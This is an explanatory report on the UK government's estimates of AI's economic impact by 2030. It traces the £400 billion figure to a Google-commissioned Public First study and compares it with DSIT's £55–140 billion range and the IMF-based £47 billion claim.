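# UK government estimates of AI's economic impact by 2030: the £400 billion and £120 billion figures

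## What the minister told Parliament, and what the figures measure

The UK government has published two figures for what artificial intelligence could add to the country's economy by 2030. One is £400 billion. The other is a range of £55 billion to £140 billion, with a central value of £120 billion. Kanishka Narayan, the Minister for Artificial Intelligence, gave both figures on 26 October 2026 in reply to a written question, which members of Parliament use to ask a department for information on the record. Ben Spencer, the Conservative MP for Runnymede and Weybridge, who speaks for the opposition on AI, asked the question, number 32092.

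The AI Opportunities Action Plan, which the technology investor Matt Clifford wrote and the government published in January 2025, says AI adoption could add £400 billion to the economy by 2030. Spencer asked what evidence supported that figure and whether the government would publish the analysis.

In his reply, published in UK Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), Narayan wrote that the £400 billion figure came from a published 2023 report that Google commissioned from the consultancy Public First. Public First estimated that generative AI could create over £400 billion in value for the UK by 2030. Narayan also cited a newer government assessment that wider use of AI, together with spending on data, might raise the UK's productivity growth by between 0.4 and 1.3 percentage points. This would add £55 billion to £140 billion to gross value added in 2030, with a "central adoption estimate"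 of £120 billion. He called these estimates "hugely uncertain".

Narayan has held the post since 20 July 2026, jointly in the Cabinet Office and the new Department for Business, Innovation, Science and Trade, according to his official government biography, *The Rt Hon Kanishka Narayan MP*. Before that he was a junior minister in the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT), whose analysts made the lower estimate. The government scrapped DSIT in the same reshuffle and moved its remit into the new business department, according to The Next Web's *Kanishka Narayan becomes the UK’s first cabinet-level AI minister*.

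### An old estimate with new publicity

The press reported the answer in early November. Stan (2026), in *UK AI growth figure of £400bn came from a Google report*, wrote that the government "now expects" £55 billion to £140 billion, but also pointed out that Narayan did not withdraw the £400 billion figure. Narayan gave its source and cited a newer assessment, without telling Spencer whether the new assessment replaced the old figure. The words "now expects" could easily mislead readers into thinking that ministers had just cut their forecast by two thirds.

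The lower range was also a year old. DSIT used it on 21 October 2025 in *AI Growth Lab* (2025), a consultation on letting firms test AI products under relaxed rules. Four weeks later, Baroness Lloyd of Effra gave the House of Lords the same range on the government's behalf, in an exchange reproduced on a parliamentary records website as Parallel Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence* (2025). The UK government published the method on 28 January 2026 in *AI Skills Boost* (2026), an explainer for a training scheme, so anyone could have checked the calculation before it drew attention in November. The explainer's worked example gives £117 billion, which rounds to Narayan's £120 billion. The range appeared again in June in a policy paper on AI in industry, the UK government's *Interim government response to the AI Champions’ AI Adoption Plans* (2026).

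Lloyd also attributed the range to the OECD, the intergovernmental organisation of mostly rich countries. The percentage points come from an OECD study, but according to a footnote in the consultation, the range in pounds reflects DSIT's own analysis and assumptions and "is not an official OECD estimate".

### Value added, productivity and the baseline

Gross value added (GVA) is the value of what an economy produces minus the goods and services used up in producing it. A bakery that sells £300,000 of bread in a year and spends £120,000 on flour, power and packaging has a GVA of £180,000. The total for all producers is close to gross domestic product (GDP), which adds taxes on products and subtracts subsidies on them. UK GVA in 2024 was about £2,568 billion. An extra £120 billion of GVA would go partly to wages and partly to profits, and the Treasury would collect only a share in tax.

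Labour productivity is output per hour worked or per worker. The UK government's explainer puts average gross value added (GVA) per worker at about £77,000 in 2024. If total hours worked stay the same and output per hour rises by 1%, GVA also rises by 1%. DSIT converts productivity gains into pounds this way, so its method depends on hours staying the same. If AI lets a firm do its existing work with fewer staff, and those who leave find no other job, productivity rises but the economy's total output does not.

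The 0.4 to 1.3 in Narayan's answer are percentage points, the unit for a difference between two percentages. If productivity would have grown by 1% in a year, an extra 1.3 percentage points more than doubles that growth, to 2.3%. Narayan did not say what period the addition covers. In the explainer, it applies to annual growth over a decade, so it compounds. The medium value of 0.97 points a year leaves productivity 10.1% higher after ten years.

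DSIT measured these gains against a baseline, the path the economy would otherwise have taken. It took GVA in 2024 and added about 10.6% of growth up to 2030, from the March 2025 forecasts of the Office for Budget Responsibility, the UK's independent fiscal forecaster. This gives a baseline of £2,840 billion. A gain of £55 billion is 1.9% of that, £117 billion is 4.1% and £140 billion is 4.9%. In 2030, statisticians will be able to measure only the economy with AI in it, not the baseline. GVA could therefore be well below £2,840 billion even if AI had added £120 billion, or above it for reasons other than AI.

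The figures are scenarios, which calculate what would follow if certain assumptions held, rather than forecasts of what will happen. The explainer includes a simple example for the training scheme. The government hopes to train 10 million workers, and its analysts "cautiously assume" that training raises each one's output by 1%. For ten million workers each producing £77,000 a year, a 1% increase is worth a little over £7.5 billion a year. The arithmetic is sound, but the result depends on the assumed 1%.

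DSIT's range works in the same way on a larger scale, using three scenarios in which firms adopt AI slowly, at a medium pace or rapidly. The two ends are therefore not a statistical margin of error, and the explainer gives no probability for any of the scenarios. "Central" in Narayan's answer matches the medium scenario. Nothing in the published method supports reading it as "most likely", and it is not the midpoint of the range, which is £97.5 billion.

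### One growth path, three numbers

"Worth £X billion by 2030" can mean several things. A hypothetical economy would produce £1,000 billion every year without AI. From 2026, AI adds a further £10 billion to its annual output each year, which is roughly one percentage point of growth.

| Year | Output without AI (£bn) | Output with AI (£bn) | Gain in that year (£bn) | Running total of gains (£bn) |
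|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2026 | 1,000 | 1,010 | 10 | 10 |
| 2027 | 1,000 | 1,020 | 20 | 30 |
| 2028 | 1,000 | 1,030 | 30 | 60 |
| 2029 | 1,000 | 1,040 | 40 | 100 |
| 2030 | 1,000 | 1,050 | 50 | 150 |

The yearly addition is £10 billion. The level gain in 2030, meaning how much larger the economy is that year than it would otherwise have been, is £50 billion. The cumulative gain, meaning the sum of the level gains in all five years, is £150 billion. A press officer could accurately use any of these figures in a headline, although the largest is fifteen times the smallest.

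DSIT estimates a gain of £55 billion to £140 billion in the level of GVA in the year 2030. Official wording has often made this unclear. The UK government's *New blueprint for AI regulation could speed up planning approvals*, the press release that accompanied the October 2025 consultation, said productivity might improve by 1.3 percentage points "every year – worth the equivalent of £140 billion". Under the method DSIT published in January, the £140 billion is the difference in GVA between two scenarios for 2030, not a new £140 billion each year as the wording suggests.

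Ministers used a different measure earlier, when they launched the Action Plan in January 2025. They cited the International Monetary Fund for a possible productivity gain of 1.5 percentage points a year, worth up to "an average £47 billion" each year over a decade, according to the announcement reprinted in About Manchester's *Government plans to unleash AI into Britain’s veins*. That growth is faster than in DSIT's rapid scenario, but the sum is a third as large, probably because £47 billion is one year's addition to annual output. In 2024, 1.5% of GVA was about £39 billion, and this amount rises as the economy grows. Ten additions averaging £47 billion would leave annual output around £470 billion higher by the end of the decade.

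Boston Consulting Group's *The UK's £1 Trillion AI Opportunity Methodology* estimates that AI will add 0.3 to 0.8 percentage points a year to UK productivity, and converts this into a cumulative £400 billion to £1 trillion of GDP over a decade. The £400 billion matches the number in the Action Plan, but the two figures are otherwise unrelated.

Public First's £400 billion is most probably a level gain, meaning an economy whose annual output is £400 billion larger. Stanton (2025), in *Unlocking the £200 Billion AI Opportunity*, an article for Public First, described it as "up to £400 billion in annual economic growth". Taken literally, that would be growth of some 16% a year, so he presumably meant a level gain. Press coverage from 2023 fits this reading. Williams (2023), in *AI tech shift is ‘most profound’ seen in our lifetimes*, reported that Google's study put the boost at around 2.6%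 growth a year by 2030. Compounded over six years, 2.6% makes an economy about 17% larger, and 17% of UK GVA in 2024 is roughly £430 billion. If this reading is right, the £400 billion and the £120 billion are the same kind of quantity for the same year, and a difference in definition does not explain the gap between them.

### The multiplication behind most of the estimates

Most estimates of AI's effect on productivity start with work tasks, such as drafting a letter or checking an invoice. They multiply three quantities: the share of tasks that AI could do or speed up (task exposure), the time AI saves on those tasks, and the share of firms or workers that use it (the adoption rate).

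Imagine 100 hours of work spread across an economy. Tasks that AI could help with take up 40 of them. Where people use AI on such tasks they finish 30% faster, which would save 12 hours if every firm had adopted it. Only a quarter of firms have, so the saving is 3 hours:

40% × 30% × 25% = 3%

The same output now takes 97 hours. If people spend the 3 spare hours working as productively as before, output rises by about 3%. On DSIT's 2030 baseline that would be £85 billion.

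An error in any input changes the result by the same proportion. Doubling the adoption rate raises the gain to 6%, or £170 billion, and halving the time saved lowers it to 1.5%, or £43 billion. Modest differences also compound, because the inputs are multiplied together. An analyst could raise each of the three inputs by half, to 60%, 45% and 37.5%, without any of them looking outlandish, and get a gain of 10.1%. That is more than three times the first answer, which is about the ratio between £400 billion and £120 billion.

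The inputs are also hard to estimate. Exposure depends on a judgement of what AI can do in each task. According to BCG, the OECD gives tasks a yes-or-no score using O*NET, a US database of what each occupation involves. BCG scored exposure differently and separated firms that use off-the-shelf tools from those that build AI into their workflows. Its analysts acknowledge that this made their estimate depend more on the assumed productivity gain among users, so they ran several scenarios for that gain. Estimates of future adoption have to rely on an analogy, and the scenarios behind the DSIT range use the pace at which earlier technologies spread.

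The formula also omits some factors that would raise the estimate and others that would lower it. It counts time saved on work that people already do, so it leaves out new products and can hardly capture gains from redesigning how businesses work. The UK government argued in its June paper that this redesign will bring "the real gains from AI". The range that Narayan quoted also assumes no significant improvement in what AI can do, although better systems would raise both the exposed share and the time saved. The estimate would be lower if the formula deducted what firms pay for AI software and for staff to check its output, or if it allowed for the fact that an hour saved adds to GVA only when it is spent on useful work.

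## The £400 billion estimate that Google commissioned

Public First's *Google’s Impact in the UK 2023* (2023) covers the £400 billion figure in a few sentences of a long report that is mostly about Google's existing products. It is an economic impact report, which large companies commission to show what they contribute to a country. Google released it in July 2023, and it was the company's first for the UK in three years, according to Bdaily's *Artificial intelligence to boost UK economy by £400bn* (2023).

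Google asked Public First to explore and quantify what its products were doing for British families, workers and businesses. The consultancy polled more than 4,000 members of the public and 1,000 senior business leaders, and did its own economic modelling. The first part of the report covers Search, Maps, YouTube, Android and advertising. The second covers AI and the problems it might ease, including slow growth, cyber crime and flooding.

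### £118 billion for products that already existed

Public First estimated that Google's products would help provide £118 billion of economic activity in the UK in 2023. For search advertising, for example, it estimated how much British firms spend on Google's search ads and assumed a return of eight times the spending. That multiple comes from two papers published in 2009 and an estimate by Google. One paper found that firms earn $2 for each $1 of advertising. The other found that firms get five clicks on their ordinary search results for every click on an ad, and Google estimates that an ordinary click is worth 70% as much. So for every £1 spent on advertising, firms would earn £2 from the ads and £7 from ordinary results (5 × 70% × £2), which leaves £8 after subtracting the £1 spent.

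The formula does not account for sales that firms would have made without Google, or for customers they took from a competitor, so the £118 billion is a looser measure than a gain over a baseline. It is also not part of the £400 billion, which covers generative AI in general. Some coverage conflated the two. For example, Computer Weekly's *Google research highlights UK economic benefits of widespread AI adoption* reported the £400 billion and then described the research as being specifically about what Google's products could do for the economy.

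Public First disclosed that Google commissioned the report, and said that Google supplied no additional data and does not endorse any of the estimates. The lack of endorsement is hard to reconcile with the foreword, in which Debbie Weinstein, then head of Google UK and Ireland, presented the £400 billion as "untapped potential" for every sector and industry. Google also chose some of the topics, and the report includes a chapter of its policy recommendations. None of this is evidence that anyone distorted the calculation, but the number should be checked like any other figure that suits the client, and most of those checks need details that Public First did not publish.

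### From 17,000 tasks to one figure

The AI estimate uses the task-based approach described earlier. Public First set out its method in six steps:

1. It took the list of work tasks in O*NET, the US database of occupations: about 17,000 tasks in around 800 occupations.
2. It used a large language model to classify each task by how likely AI was to cut the time it takes by at least half.
3. It weighted each task within its occupation, using O*NET's data on how important, frequent and relevant the task is.
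4. It worked out the weighted share of each occupation's tasks that AI could automate, and combined occupations into broader groups according to US employment and average wages.
5. It converted the results to UK occupations with its own crosswalk, a table that matches each American occupation to a British one.
6. It assumed, from the history of earlier general-purpose technologies (those that spread to most industries, as electricity did), that the full effect would take 10 to 20 years to arrive.

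A hypothetical payroll clerk illustrates the middle steps. Checking timesheets makes up 40% of the job by weight, answering staff queries 30%, preparing reports 20% and meeting managers 10%. If the language model picks out checking timesheets and preparing reports, 60% of the job is exposed to AI. Halving the time those tasks take would free 30% of the clerk's week.

Step 2 is about halving the time a task takes, while step 4 refers to tasks that AI could automate, and the published steps do not make clear which Public First assumed. If it counted the clerk's exposed tasks as fully automated, the saving would be 60% of the week instead of 30%. The steps also do not mention any comparison of the language model's classifications with the judgement of people who do the jobs. The calculation weights each occupation by American employment and wages, although Britain has a different mix of jobs.

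The classifications also date from the first half of 2023. AI systems have improved a great deal since then, so repeating step 2 today would probably identify more exposed work, which would raise the estimate.

### The experiments behind the optimism

In 2023, Public First cited three results on how much time generative AI saves. In an MIT paper, AI tools significantly reduced the time that mid-level professional writing takes and improved its quality. Public First took the second result, a 55% increase in programmers' productivity, from the blog of GitHub, which sells the coding assistant they used. In a working paper from the US National Bureau of Economic Research, customer support agents with AI resolved cases in 14% less time.

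These studies were reasonable to cite, and little other evidence was available so early. But only the coding result comes near the threshold in step 2, where AI has to at least halve the time. The customer support result is far below it. A year later, in a report for Microsoft, Public First summarised the early studies as showing that AI often improved productivity by around 20% to 30%, which is equivalent to cutting the time by 17% to 23%.

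The experiments also measured particular tasks done by people who already had the tool, so they could not show how many firms would adopt AI or what staff would do with the time they saved. The description of the method does not mention the experiments. They appear as illustrations just before the £400 billion figure, so a reader could easily assume that the figure was derived from them.

### What the published method leaves out

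Steps 1 to 5 estimate the share of British work that AI could speed up. To convert that share into pounds in 2030, Public First needed at least three more inputs: the adoption rate in 2030, the rule for turning time saved into output, and how much of the full effect the economy will have felt by then, since a process that takes 10 to 20 years would still be under way. It published neither these inputs nor the share itself, so a reader cannot work backwards from the £400 billion figure.

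The following calculation, which is not Public First's, shows roughly how much these choices matter. Suppose AI could halve the time spent on 30% of all paid work, saving 15% of working hours. In an economy of £2,500 billion, 15% more output is £375 billion. The table reduces that sum because AI takes time to spread, assuming steady progress and counting the seven years from 2023 to 2030. The last column makes a further reduction, because economists often apply a saving in labour time only to labour's share of national income, which is about 60%.

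| Progress towards the full effect by 2030 | All time saved becomes output (£bn) | Only labour's 60% share counts (£bn) |
|---|---|---|
| Complete | 375 | 225 |
| 7 years of 10 | 263 | 158 |
| 7 years of 20 | 131 | 79 |

The same judgement about what AI can do gives estimates from £79 billion to £375 billion. To reach £400 billion, AI would have to halve the time needed for 46% of all paid work, assuming the full effect takes ten years and all the time saved becomes output. If the full effect takes twenty years, the share rises to 91%, which is implausible. Public First therefore either assumed a timescale near the fast end of its own range or counted gains beyond the halving of task times.

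Public First also estimated in the report that generative AI tools could save the average worker over 100 hours a year, which provides a second check on the £400 billion figure. Someone who works 37 hours a week for 46 weeks does about 1,700 hours, so 100 hours is 6% of the total. If people spent those hours working as productively as before, output would rise by £140 billion to £160 billion, or perhaps £180 billion after allowing for the shorter hours of part-time staff. A gain of £400 billion would need a saving of 230 to 260 hours. Public First did not give a year for the 100 hours, and the figure may describe an earlier stage of adoption than 2030. Even so, the report does not explain why its £400 billion estimate is more than twice the gain implied by the hours saved.

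An outsider therefore could not reproduce the £400 billion from what Public First published. Anyone can download O*NET, put 17,000 questions to a language model and get an exposed share, but they would have to guess the rest and would have a good chance of getting half the figure or less. Public First also offers data tables for download, but it mentions them alongside its membership of the Market Research Society, so they are presumably the poll results. It has published the outline of its method but not the calculation, although Narayan described the underlying analysis as "already publicly available" in a reply to Spencer published by UK Parliament.

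Other estimates in the same report are easier to check. Public First valued technology that helps disabled people into work at over £30 billion a year. It counted just over a million people with suitable conditions who were out of work, assumed that employment among them could rise by over 50%, and assumed that each new worker would produce the average output. At the £77,000 per worker in the government's explainer, half a million workers would produce about £39 billion, which is broadly consistent with Public First's estimate. It is doubtful that half a million people would find jobs this way, but the report states the assumption, so readers can dispute it.

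Public First has since published fuller notes for other work. Its *Hong Kong Economic Opportunity Report 2026 Methodology Note* (2026), also for Google, includes a 60% labour share for research spending, a five-year lag between research and its results, and a 13.7% annual loss in the value of old knowledge. A critic could change any of these figures to see how it affects the results.

### What "over £400 billion by 2030" can mean

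The published method does not specify whether the £400 billion is a level gain or a cumulative one. Public First gave 2.6% annual growth as the equivalent, and the earlier calculation from that rate suggested a level gain. None of the arithmetic that follows is Public First's.

Over the seven years from 2023, growth at that rate would add between £430 billion and £490 billion to an economy of £2.2 trillion to £2.5 trillion, depending on which year's prices one uses.

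The £400 billion would represent a much smaller annual gain if it were a cumulative total. A contribution from AI that grew evenly over seven years and totalled £400 billion would be worth £14 billion in the first year, £29 billion in the second and about £100 billion in 2030, the seventh. That is below the government's central estimate of £120 billion. But the contribution would grow by only around 0.6% of the economy's size each year, which does not fit the 2.6%.

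The 2.6% has to be growth from AI alone, because a £400 billion gain accounts for nearly all of it. Public First wrote that it would turn around "the recent growth stagnation", which sounds like a statement about total growth, but growth from every other source would come on top. The official forecasts behind DSIT's baseline have the economy growing by about 1.7% a year, so with AI it would have to grow by more than 4% a year on average until 2030. If AI spreads slowly at first, as Public First assumed for earlier technologies, growth in the last few years would have to be faster still.

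A level gain is the only reading that fits the report's own growth rate. It is also the most ambitious one.

### The £200 billion for public services

Public First added that the extra growth would create £200 billion of revenue for public services. The methodology section contains no calculation for this figure, which is half of all the additional output and a high share for the state to collect.

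Another passage in the report suggests a lower figure. Public First calculated that the economy would be over 16% larger if growth had not slowed over the previous fifteen years, and equated this with over £150 billion for public services. Sixteen per cent of the economy was £350 billion to £400 billion, so the state's share of the extra output would be roughly 40%. The same share of £400 billion is about £160 billion.

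One explanation is that "over £400 billion" means much more than £400 billion. If revenue is 40% of extra output, £200 billion of revenue would need £500 billion of extra output, just above the top of the range that 2.6% growth implies. Another is that Public First rounded generously. The £200 billion is unlikely to be a cumulative total, since revenue from a gain that climbs to £400 billion over seven years would add up to more than £600 billion. Newspapers repeated the £200 billion along with the main figure. Bdaily added that the estimate ignores AI's impact on some jobs and businesses. Any losses there would also reduce the revenue.

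### Public First's later model for Microsoft

Public First has not published a correction to the £400 billion estimate. The nearest thing to a revision is its report for Microsoft, *Unlocking the UK's AI Potential*, which Bezalel (2024) announced on 15 May 2024 in a piece of the same title. The report's central estimate is that AI could increase UK GDP by £550 billion by 2035, equivalent to raising annual growth by 2%. In places, the report attributes this increase to AI and cloud computing together, so AI's own contribution may be smaller.

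Public First started from the same list of American tasks, but the method note fills several of the earlier gaps. Public First named the language model it used, OpenAI's GPT-4, and said it had prompted the model to reason step by step before giving a judgement. It weighted occupations by their share of the UK wage bill instead of relying on American pay, and it included labour's share of national income. It also assumed that generative AI would take around 20 years to spread fully, starting in 2022 and following an S-curve, which rises slowly, then quickly, then slowly again.

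Public First did not publish a 2030 figure for the newer model, but one can be estimated from a curve and the value for 2035. An S-curve that climbs from 1% of the full effect in 2022 to 99% in 2042 reaches 29% in 2030 and 80% in 2035. If 80% is worth £550 billion, then 29% is worth a little under £200 billion.

The exact shape of the curve is a guess, but it can be tested against Public First's finding that the gain in 2035 would be over £150 billion smaller if AI took five more years to spread. The curve used here gives a loss of £174 billion. Flatter curves give a larger gain for 2030, but those that still lose £150 billion from the delay give about £250 billion at most. Even without the curve, applying 2% a year for seven years to a £2.5 trillion economy gives a gain of around £370 billion. On any of these calculations, Public First's model, ten months after its report for Google, implied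 a gain of less than £400 billion by 2030, and probably about half that.

In November 2024, Public First published a study for Google Cloud, Google's computing business (Chatterjee, 2024). The study's summary, *Generative AI could save UK's public sector up to £38 billion*, still repeats the older estimate of £400 billion by 2030 as an earlier finding and does not mention the Microsoft model.

The two 2024 studies also give different estimates of public sector savings. Public First's study for Google Cloud put the possible savings at up to £38 billion a year by 2030, while its study for Microsoft, six months earlier, put them at over £12 billion by the same year. The two figures may not contradict each other, because the lower one covers routine tasks and administration and the higher one is an upper limit.

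### How Google has used the figure since

In its launch post, *Unlocking the AI-powered opportunity in the UK* (2023), Google wrote that AI could create the £400 billion in value "under the right conditions", and called on the public, private and third sectors to work together. It did not say how much of that value AI would create if the conditions were only partly met.

The £400 billion figure next appeared in September 2024 in Google's policy paper *Unlocking the UK's AI Potential*, which shares its main title with the Microsoft report. The paper quotes the figure in its foreword and introduction to support a list of requests to the government. Google attributed the figure to "Google and Public First's" 2023 report, although Public First had written that Google did not endorse its estimates.

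On 25 April 2025 Google warned that the UK could miss £200 billion of the predicted £400 billion. According to the executive summary of *AI Works* (2025), Google's report with Public First on short AI training courses for school staff, small businesses and trade union members, that £200 billion depends on workers adopting AI and using it productively. It is unrelated to the £200 billion of public revenue in the 2023 report. Weinstein, by then president of Google for Europe, the Middle East and Africa, told the PA news agency that the findings were a "call to arms", as Morningstar's *UK Risks Missing £200 Billion AI Boost, Google Warns* reported. In her post *AI’s potential to tackle the UK’s productivity puzzle*, Weinstein (2025) wrote that two thirds of workers had never used generative AI at work.

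The warning is less well supported than the headlines suggested. In the body of the report, Google wrote that "up to half" of the potential depends on adoption, but it cited only "subsequent analysis" and gave no calculation or reference. The executive summary leaves out the words "up to".

It is also unclear what the other half would be, because in a calculation based on time saved, the whole gain depends on somebody using AI. Google may have meant that firms will build some AI into their systems without workers having to choose it, but it did not explain. The warning does confirm that the £400 billion assumes widespread use by workers, an assumption left unstated in the 2023 method.

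Google also reported that people who took the courses saved 122 hours a year, against the 100 hours that Public First had modelled. This is the only comparison the company made between a figure from the modelling and results from British workplaces. The participants estimated the 122 hours themselves, and they had just had several hours of training. Even if every worker in the country saved 122 hours a year, that would be only about half the saving that a £400 billion gain requires.

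Public First's *Google's Economic Impact in the UK* succeeded the 2023 report in mid-2026. It raises the estimate for Google's products from £118 billion to £140 billion, and most of its new research is about how people use AI. Public First found that use at work had more than doubled in a year, the condition Google had attached to half of the £400 billion. But the report contains no estimate of what AI will be worth to the economy by 2030. In the foreword and summary, Google wrote only that AI "could unlock enormous value".

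## How £400 billion became a government figure

In September 2024 Google quoted the £400 billion in support of its requests to the new Labour government. Four months later the figure appeared in an official document, the Action Plan. Matt Clifford was already working on the plan when Google published its paper. Peter Kyle, then Secretary of State for Science, Innovation and Technology, had asked him for it in July, according to Kyle's Commons statement, reproduced in Parallel Parliament's *Monday 13th January 2025* (2025). A footnote in the plan gives 15 October 2024 as the date Public First's report was consulted. Google's paper may have prompted this, but no published document shows that it did. Public First's newer model, built for Microsoft, was five months old by then and implied a much smaller gain by 2030, but Clifford did not cite it.

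### One sentence in the Action Plan

The UK government's *AI Opportunities Action Plan*, published on 13 January 2025, includes the £400 billion figure once. In a passage on what stops private firms from using AI, Clifford wrote that "AI adoption could grow the UK economy by an additional £400 billion by 2030" through more innovation and higher productivity at work. Three recommendations follow: to support adoption through the new Industrial Strategy, to appoint AI champions in sectors such as life sciences and finance, and to reach firms across the country through local bodies, trade associations and supply chains.

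Public First had written that generative AI tools could create over £400 billion in value, and Google's launch post added "under the right conditions". Clifford kept the "could", but his wording is firmer because he referred to the economy growing by an additional £400 billion, whereas "value" can include benefits outside GDP, such as time that people save at home. Public First equated its figure with 2.6% annual growth, though, so Clifford probably understood it correctly.

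He also attributed the £400 billion to AI in general rather than to generative AI. Some of the uses he praised a few pages earlier, such as detecting anomalies for the police or diagnosing lung cancer from chest scans, usually rely on other kinds of AI. If £400 billion were right for generative AI alone, the total for all AI would be higher.

The footnote names Public First and the title *Google's Impact in the UK 2023*, and gives the year as 2024. It omits that Google commissioned the report, though a reader could have learned this within minutes by looking the report up. The main text does not indicate that the number came from outside government.

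Clifford was not presenting an economic appraisal, and other numbers in the same chapter have weaker evidence behind them. His footnote for the claim that AI assistants can free up as much as 20% of an employee's time reads "Business leader interviews, August 2024".

The plan's official status is ambiguous. The government's website labels it an independent report, and Clifford wrote it in the first person. But Kyle wrote a foreword and presented it to Parliament as a command paper, the form ministers use for major policy documents. Keir Starmer, then Prime Minister, wrote in the UK government's formal response that he was "happy to endorse it". The response gives an answer, such as "Agree", and a delivery date for each recommendation. The government could accept a recommendation to appoint sector champions without checking the £400 billion figure, but from then on officials could cite that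 figure from a document the Prime Minister had endorsed.

### The £47 billion in the launch announcement

Starmer's office announced the plan with a different figure, up to £47 billion a year over a decade. The UK government's *Prime Minister sets out blueprint to turbocharge AI* (2025) bases this figure on an International Monetary Fund (IMF) estimate of up to 1.5 percentage points of extra productivity a year "if AI is fully embraced".

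The 1.5 points come from a box by the economist Marina Tavares in the IMF's *Slowdown in Global Medium-Term Growth* (2024), a chapter of the *World Economic Outlook*. Tavares first sorted jobs by exposure, meaning how far AI could affect the work, and complementarity, meaning how likely AI is to help the person doing the job instead of replacing them. A manager's job might rank high on both, while a clerk's might rank high only on exposure. In advanced economies about 60% of jobs are exposed, and Tavares expected AI to make workers more productive in half of those.

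A model of the whole economy then estimates what follows. AI affects output in the model in three ways:

- Some tasks move from people to AI, which completes them more efficiently.
- Workers whose skills complement AI get more done.
- AI may also raise productivity across the board, which encourages firms to invest and to hire.

Tavares set the model's parameters so that it resembles the British economy. She chose the UK because its workforce is highly exposed to AI and because data exist on what assets British households own. Those data are necessary to calculate who receives the profits from AI as well as the wages.

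She ran two scenarios. With only the first two effects, output is almost 10% higher once the economy has fully adjusted. Adding the general productivity boost raises this to 16%. Most of the gain in both scenarios comes from capital deepening, meaning firms equip each worker with more machinery and software. Total factor productivity, the part of output that the amounts of labour and capital do not explain, rises by almost 4% in the second scenario and by less in the first.

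Tavares gave a range for the UK of about 0.9% to 1.5% a year, equivalent to total gains of just under 10% to 16% spread over ten years. The upper end therefore requires the more favourable scenario and the whole adjustment within a decade, although she wrote only that the gains come "primarily" in the first decade. The government quoted only the top of the range. Its condition that AI be "fully embraced" also differs from hers, since the top of her range depends on the assumed productivity boost. That assumption was difficult to check when the box appeared, because the paper it cited for details of the model was still unpublished.

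The announcement introduced the IMF estimate with a promise of "more money in the pockets of working people". In Tavares's results, every group gains, but incomes rise by only 2% for low-income workers and by almost 14% for high-income workers. Cazzaniga (2024) had already warned in *Gen-AI*, the IMF staff study on which the box draws, that inequality could grow if AI mostly complements high earners.

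A later IMF paper, *Unlocking AI-Led Productivity Growth in the United Kingdom* (Bellon, Deb and colleagues, 2026), cites a 2025 study that puts the UK's gain at 0.1 to 0.5 percentage points a year, at least two thirds below the earlier estimate of 1.5. Most of the difference between 1.5 and 0.5 arises because the earlier estimate includes extra investment, while the 2025 study measures only total factor productivity. The almost 4% gain in Tavares's second scenario is about 0.4% a year over a decade, which falls within the newer range. Bellon and colleagues also found that estimates of AI's effect on total factor productivity over a decade range from below 1% to 35%.

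### What £47 billion a year would mean in 2030

The government published no calculation for the £47 billion in the announcement, and "an average £47 billion to the UK each year over a decade" can be read in at least three ways. It could mean that AI adds a further £47 billion to annual output each year, that annual output is £47 billion higher on average across the decade than it would otherwise have been or, if a reader overlooks "each year", that the gain totals £47 billion over the decade.

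The growth rate is one way to test them. The figures below assume that the gains start in 2025. They use DSIT's later baseline, which puts GVA at £2,840 billion in 2030, and extend it to 2034 at the same pace. In the last two rows, the gain grows by the same amount each year.

| Meaning of £47 billion | Extra growth needed (percentage points a year) | Level gain in 2030 (£bn) | Level gain in 2034 (£bn) |
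|---|---|---|---|
| Yearly addition to annual output | 1.5 | 265 | 490 |
| Average level gain over the decade | 0.3 | 51 | 85 |
| Total for the decade | 0.03 | 5 | 9 |

Only the first reading fits the IMF's rate. An extra 1.5% of growth a year leaves annual output about £490 billion higher after ten years. That is an average addition of £49 billion each year, which is close to £47 billion given that the government's baseline is unknown. At the same growth rate, the average gain in the level of annual output over the ten years would be about £250 billion, far more than £47 billion.

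So the launch announcement implied a gain of roughly £265 billion in 2030, though most people would take its wording to mean £47 billion. The implied gain is about two thirds of Clifford's £400 billion. The two figures are still inconsistent, because even at the IMF's fastest rate the gain would not pass £400 billion until 2033.

The result for 2030 also depends on when AI starts to raise growth, and the box doesn't give a date. The Tony Blair Institute's *The Economic Case for Reimagining the State* reported that prominent forecasters were starting to tentatively include gains from 2027. Four years of gains at 1.5% a year would be worth about £175 billion in 2030, and at 0.9% about £105 billion. If the gains start that late, the IMF's range for the UK includes the £120 billion that Narayan later gave as the government's central estimate.

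Journalists could not work this out from the announcement. Fortune (2025) kept the official wording and reported £47 billion "each year over a decade". Channelweb's *UK government unveils multibillion-pound AI investment plan to boost national capacity* reported £47 billion in benefits "over a decade", which is the third reading. On that reading, the gain in 2030 would be about a fiftieth of what the IMF's rate implies.

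### From extra growth to a skills gap

The earliest official use of the lower range appears to be in DSIT's AI Growth Lab consultation of 21 October 2025. In another release that week, about keeping business data in the UK, the government wrote that AI could add "as much as £140 billion to UK output each year by 2030". WIRED reported that ministers had known of the lower estimate since at least November 2025, according to Bot Mutiny's *UK Government's £400 Billion AI Boost Figure Came From a Google-Commissioned Report* (2026). The consultation puts that date a few weeks earlier, which matters because of what another part of government published at the end of October.

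On 29 October, eight days after the consultation opened, Skills England, the government agency responsible for skills and apprenticeships, issued a press release titled *Help for UK businesses to fill £400bn AI skills gap*. It announced a report on AI training by Nisreen Ameen of Royal Holloway, University of London, and three accompanying tools: a framework of AI skills, a model of how organisations adopt AI, and a checklist for employers. Under the headline, the agency promised that the tools would "help unlock up to £400bn growth potential by 2030".

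Further down in the release, Skills England wrote that AI adoption could boost the economy by up to £400 billion by 2030, "according to the AI Opportunities Action Plan". The release does not name Public First or mention Google's role in the estimate. It does include a supportive statement from Katie O'Donovan, Google's director of public policy, who referred only to a boost "worth billions".

The second sentence of Skills England's *Executive summary with introduction and next steps* (2025) credits the figure to the Action Plan and then to *Google's Impact in the UK 2023* and Public First. The press release announcing the report, which far more people were likely to read, left out the original source.

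Skills England also changed "over £400 billion" to "up to £400 billion", which turned a minimum into a maximum. The new wording sounds more cautious, but it was not based on any new analysis.

The headline went further, presenting the £400 billion as the cost of a skills gap. A skills gap is the difference between the skills employers need and those workers have, and its cost is the output lost as a result. The £400 billion is an estimate of the whole gain from AI. It could be the cost of a skills gap only if all of that gain depended on training that workers lacked, but some people were already using AI productively at work. Even Google, which had an incentive to make the case for training, had said in April that up to half of the £400 billion depended on workers adopting AI.

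Ameen's report does not supply the missing calculation. She used six workshops, a roundtable of senior figures and desk research to identify what prevents people from learning AI skills. The barriers included weak basic digital skills, the cost of training, and employers' uncertainty about what their staff need to know. She warns that the workshops "are not designed to be statistically representative". The report provides useful evidence about these barriers, but no method for estimating their economic cost.

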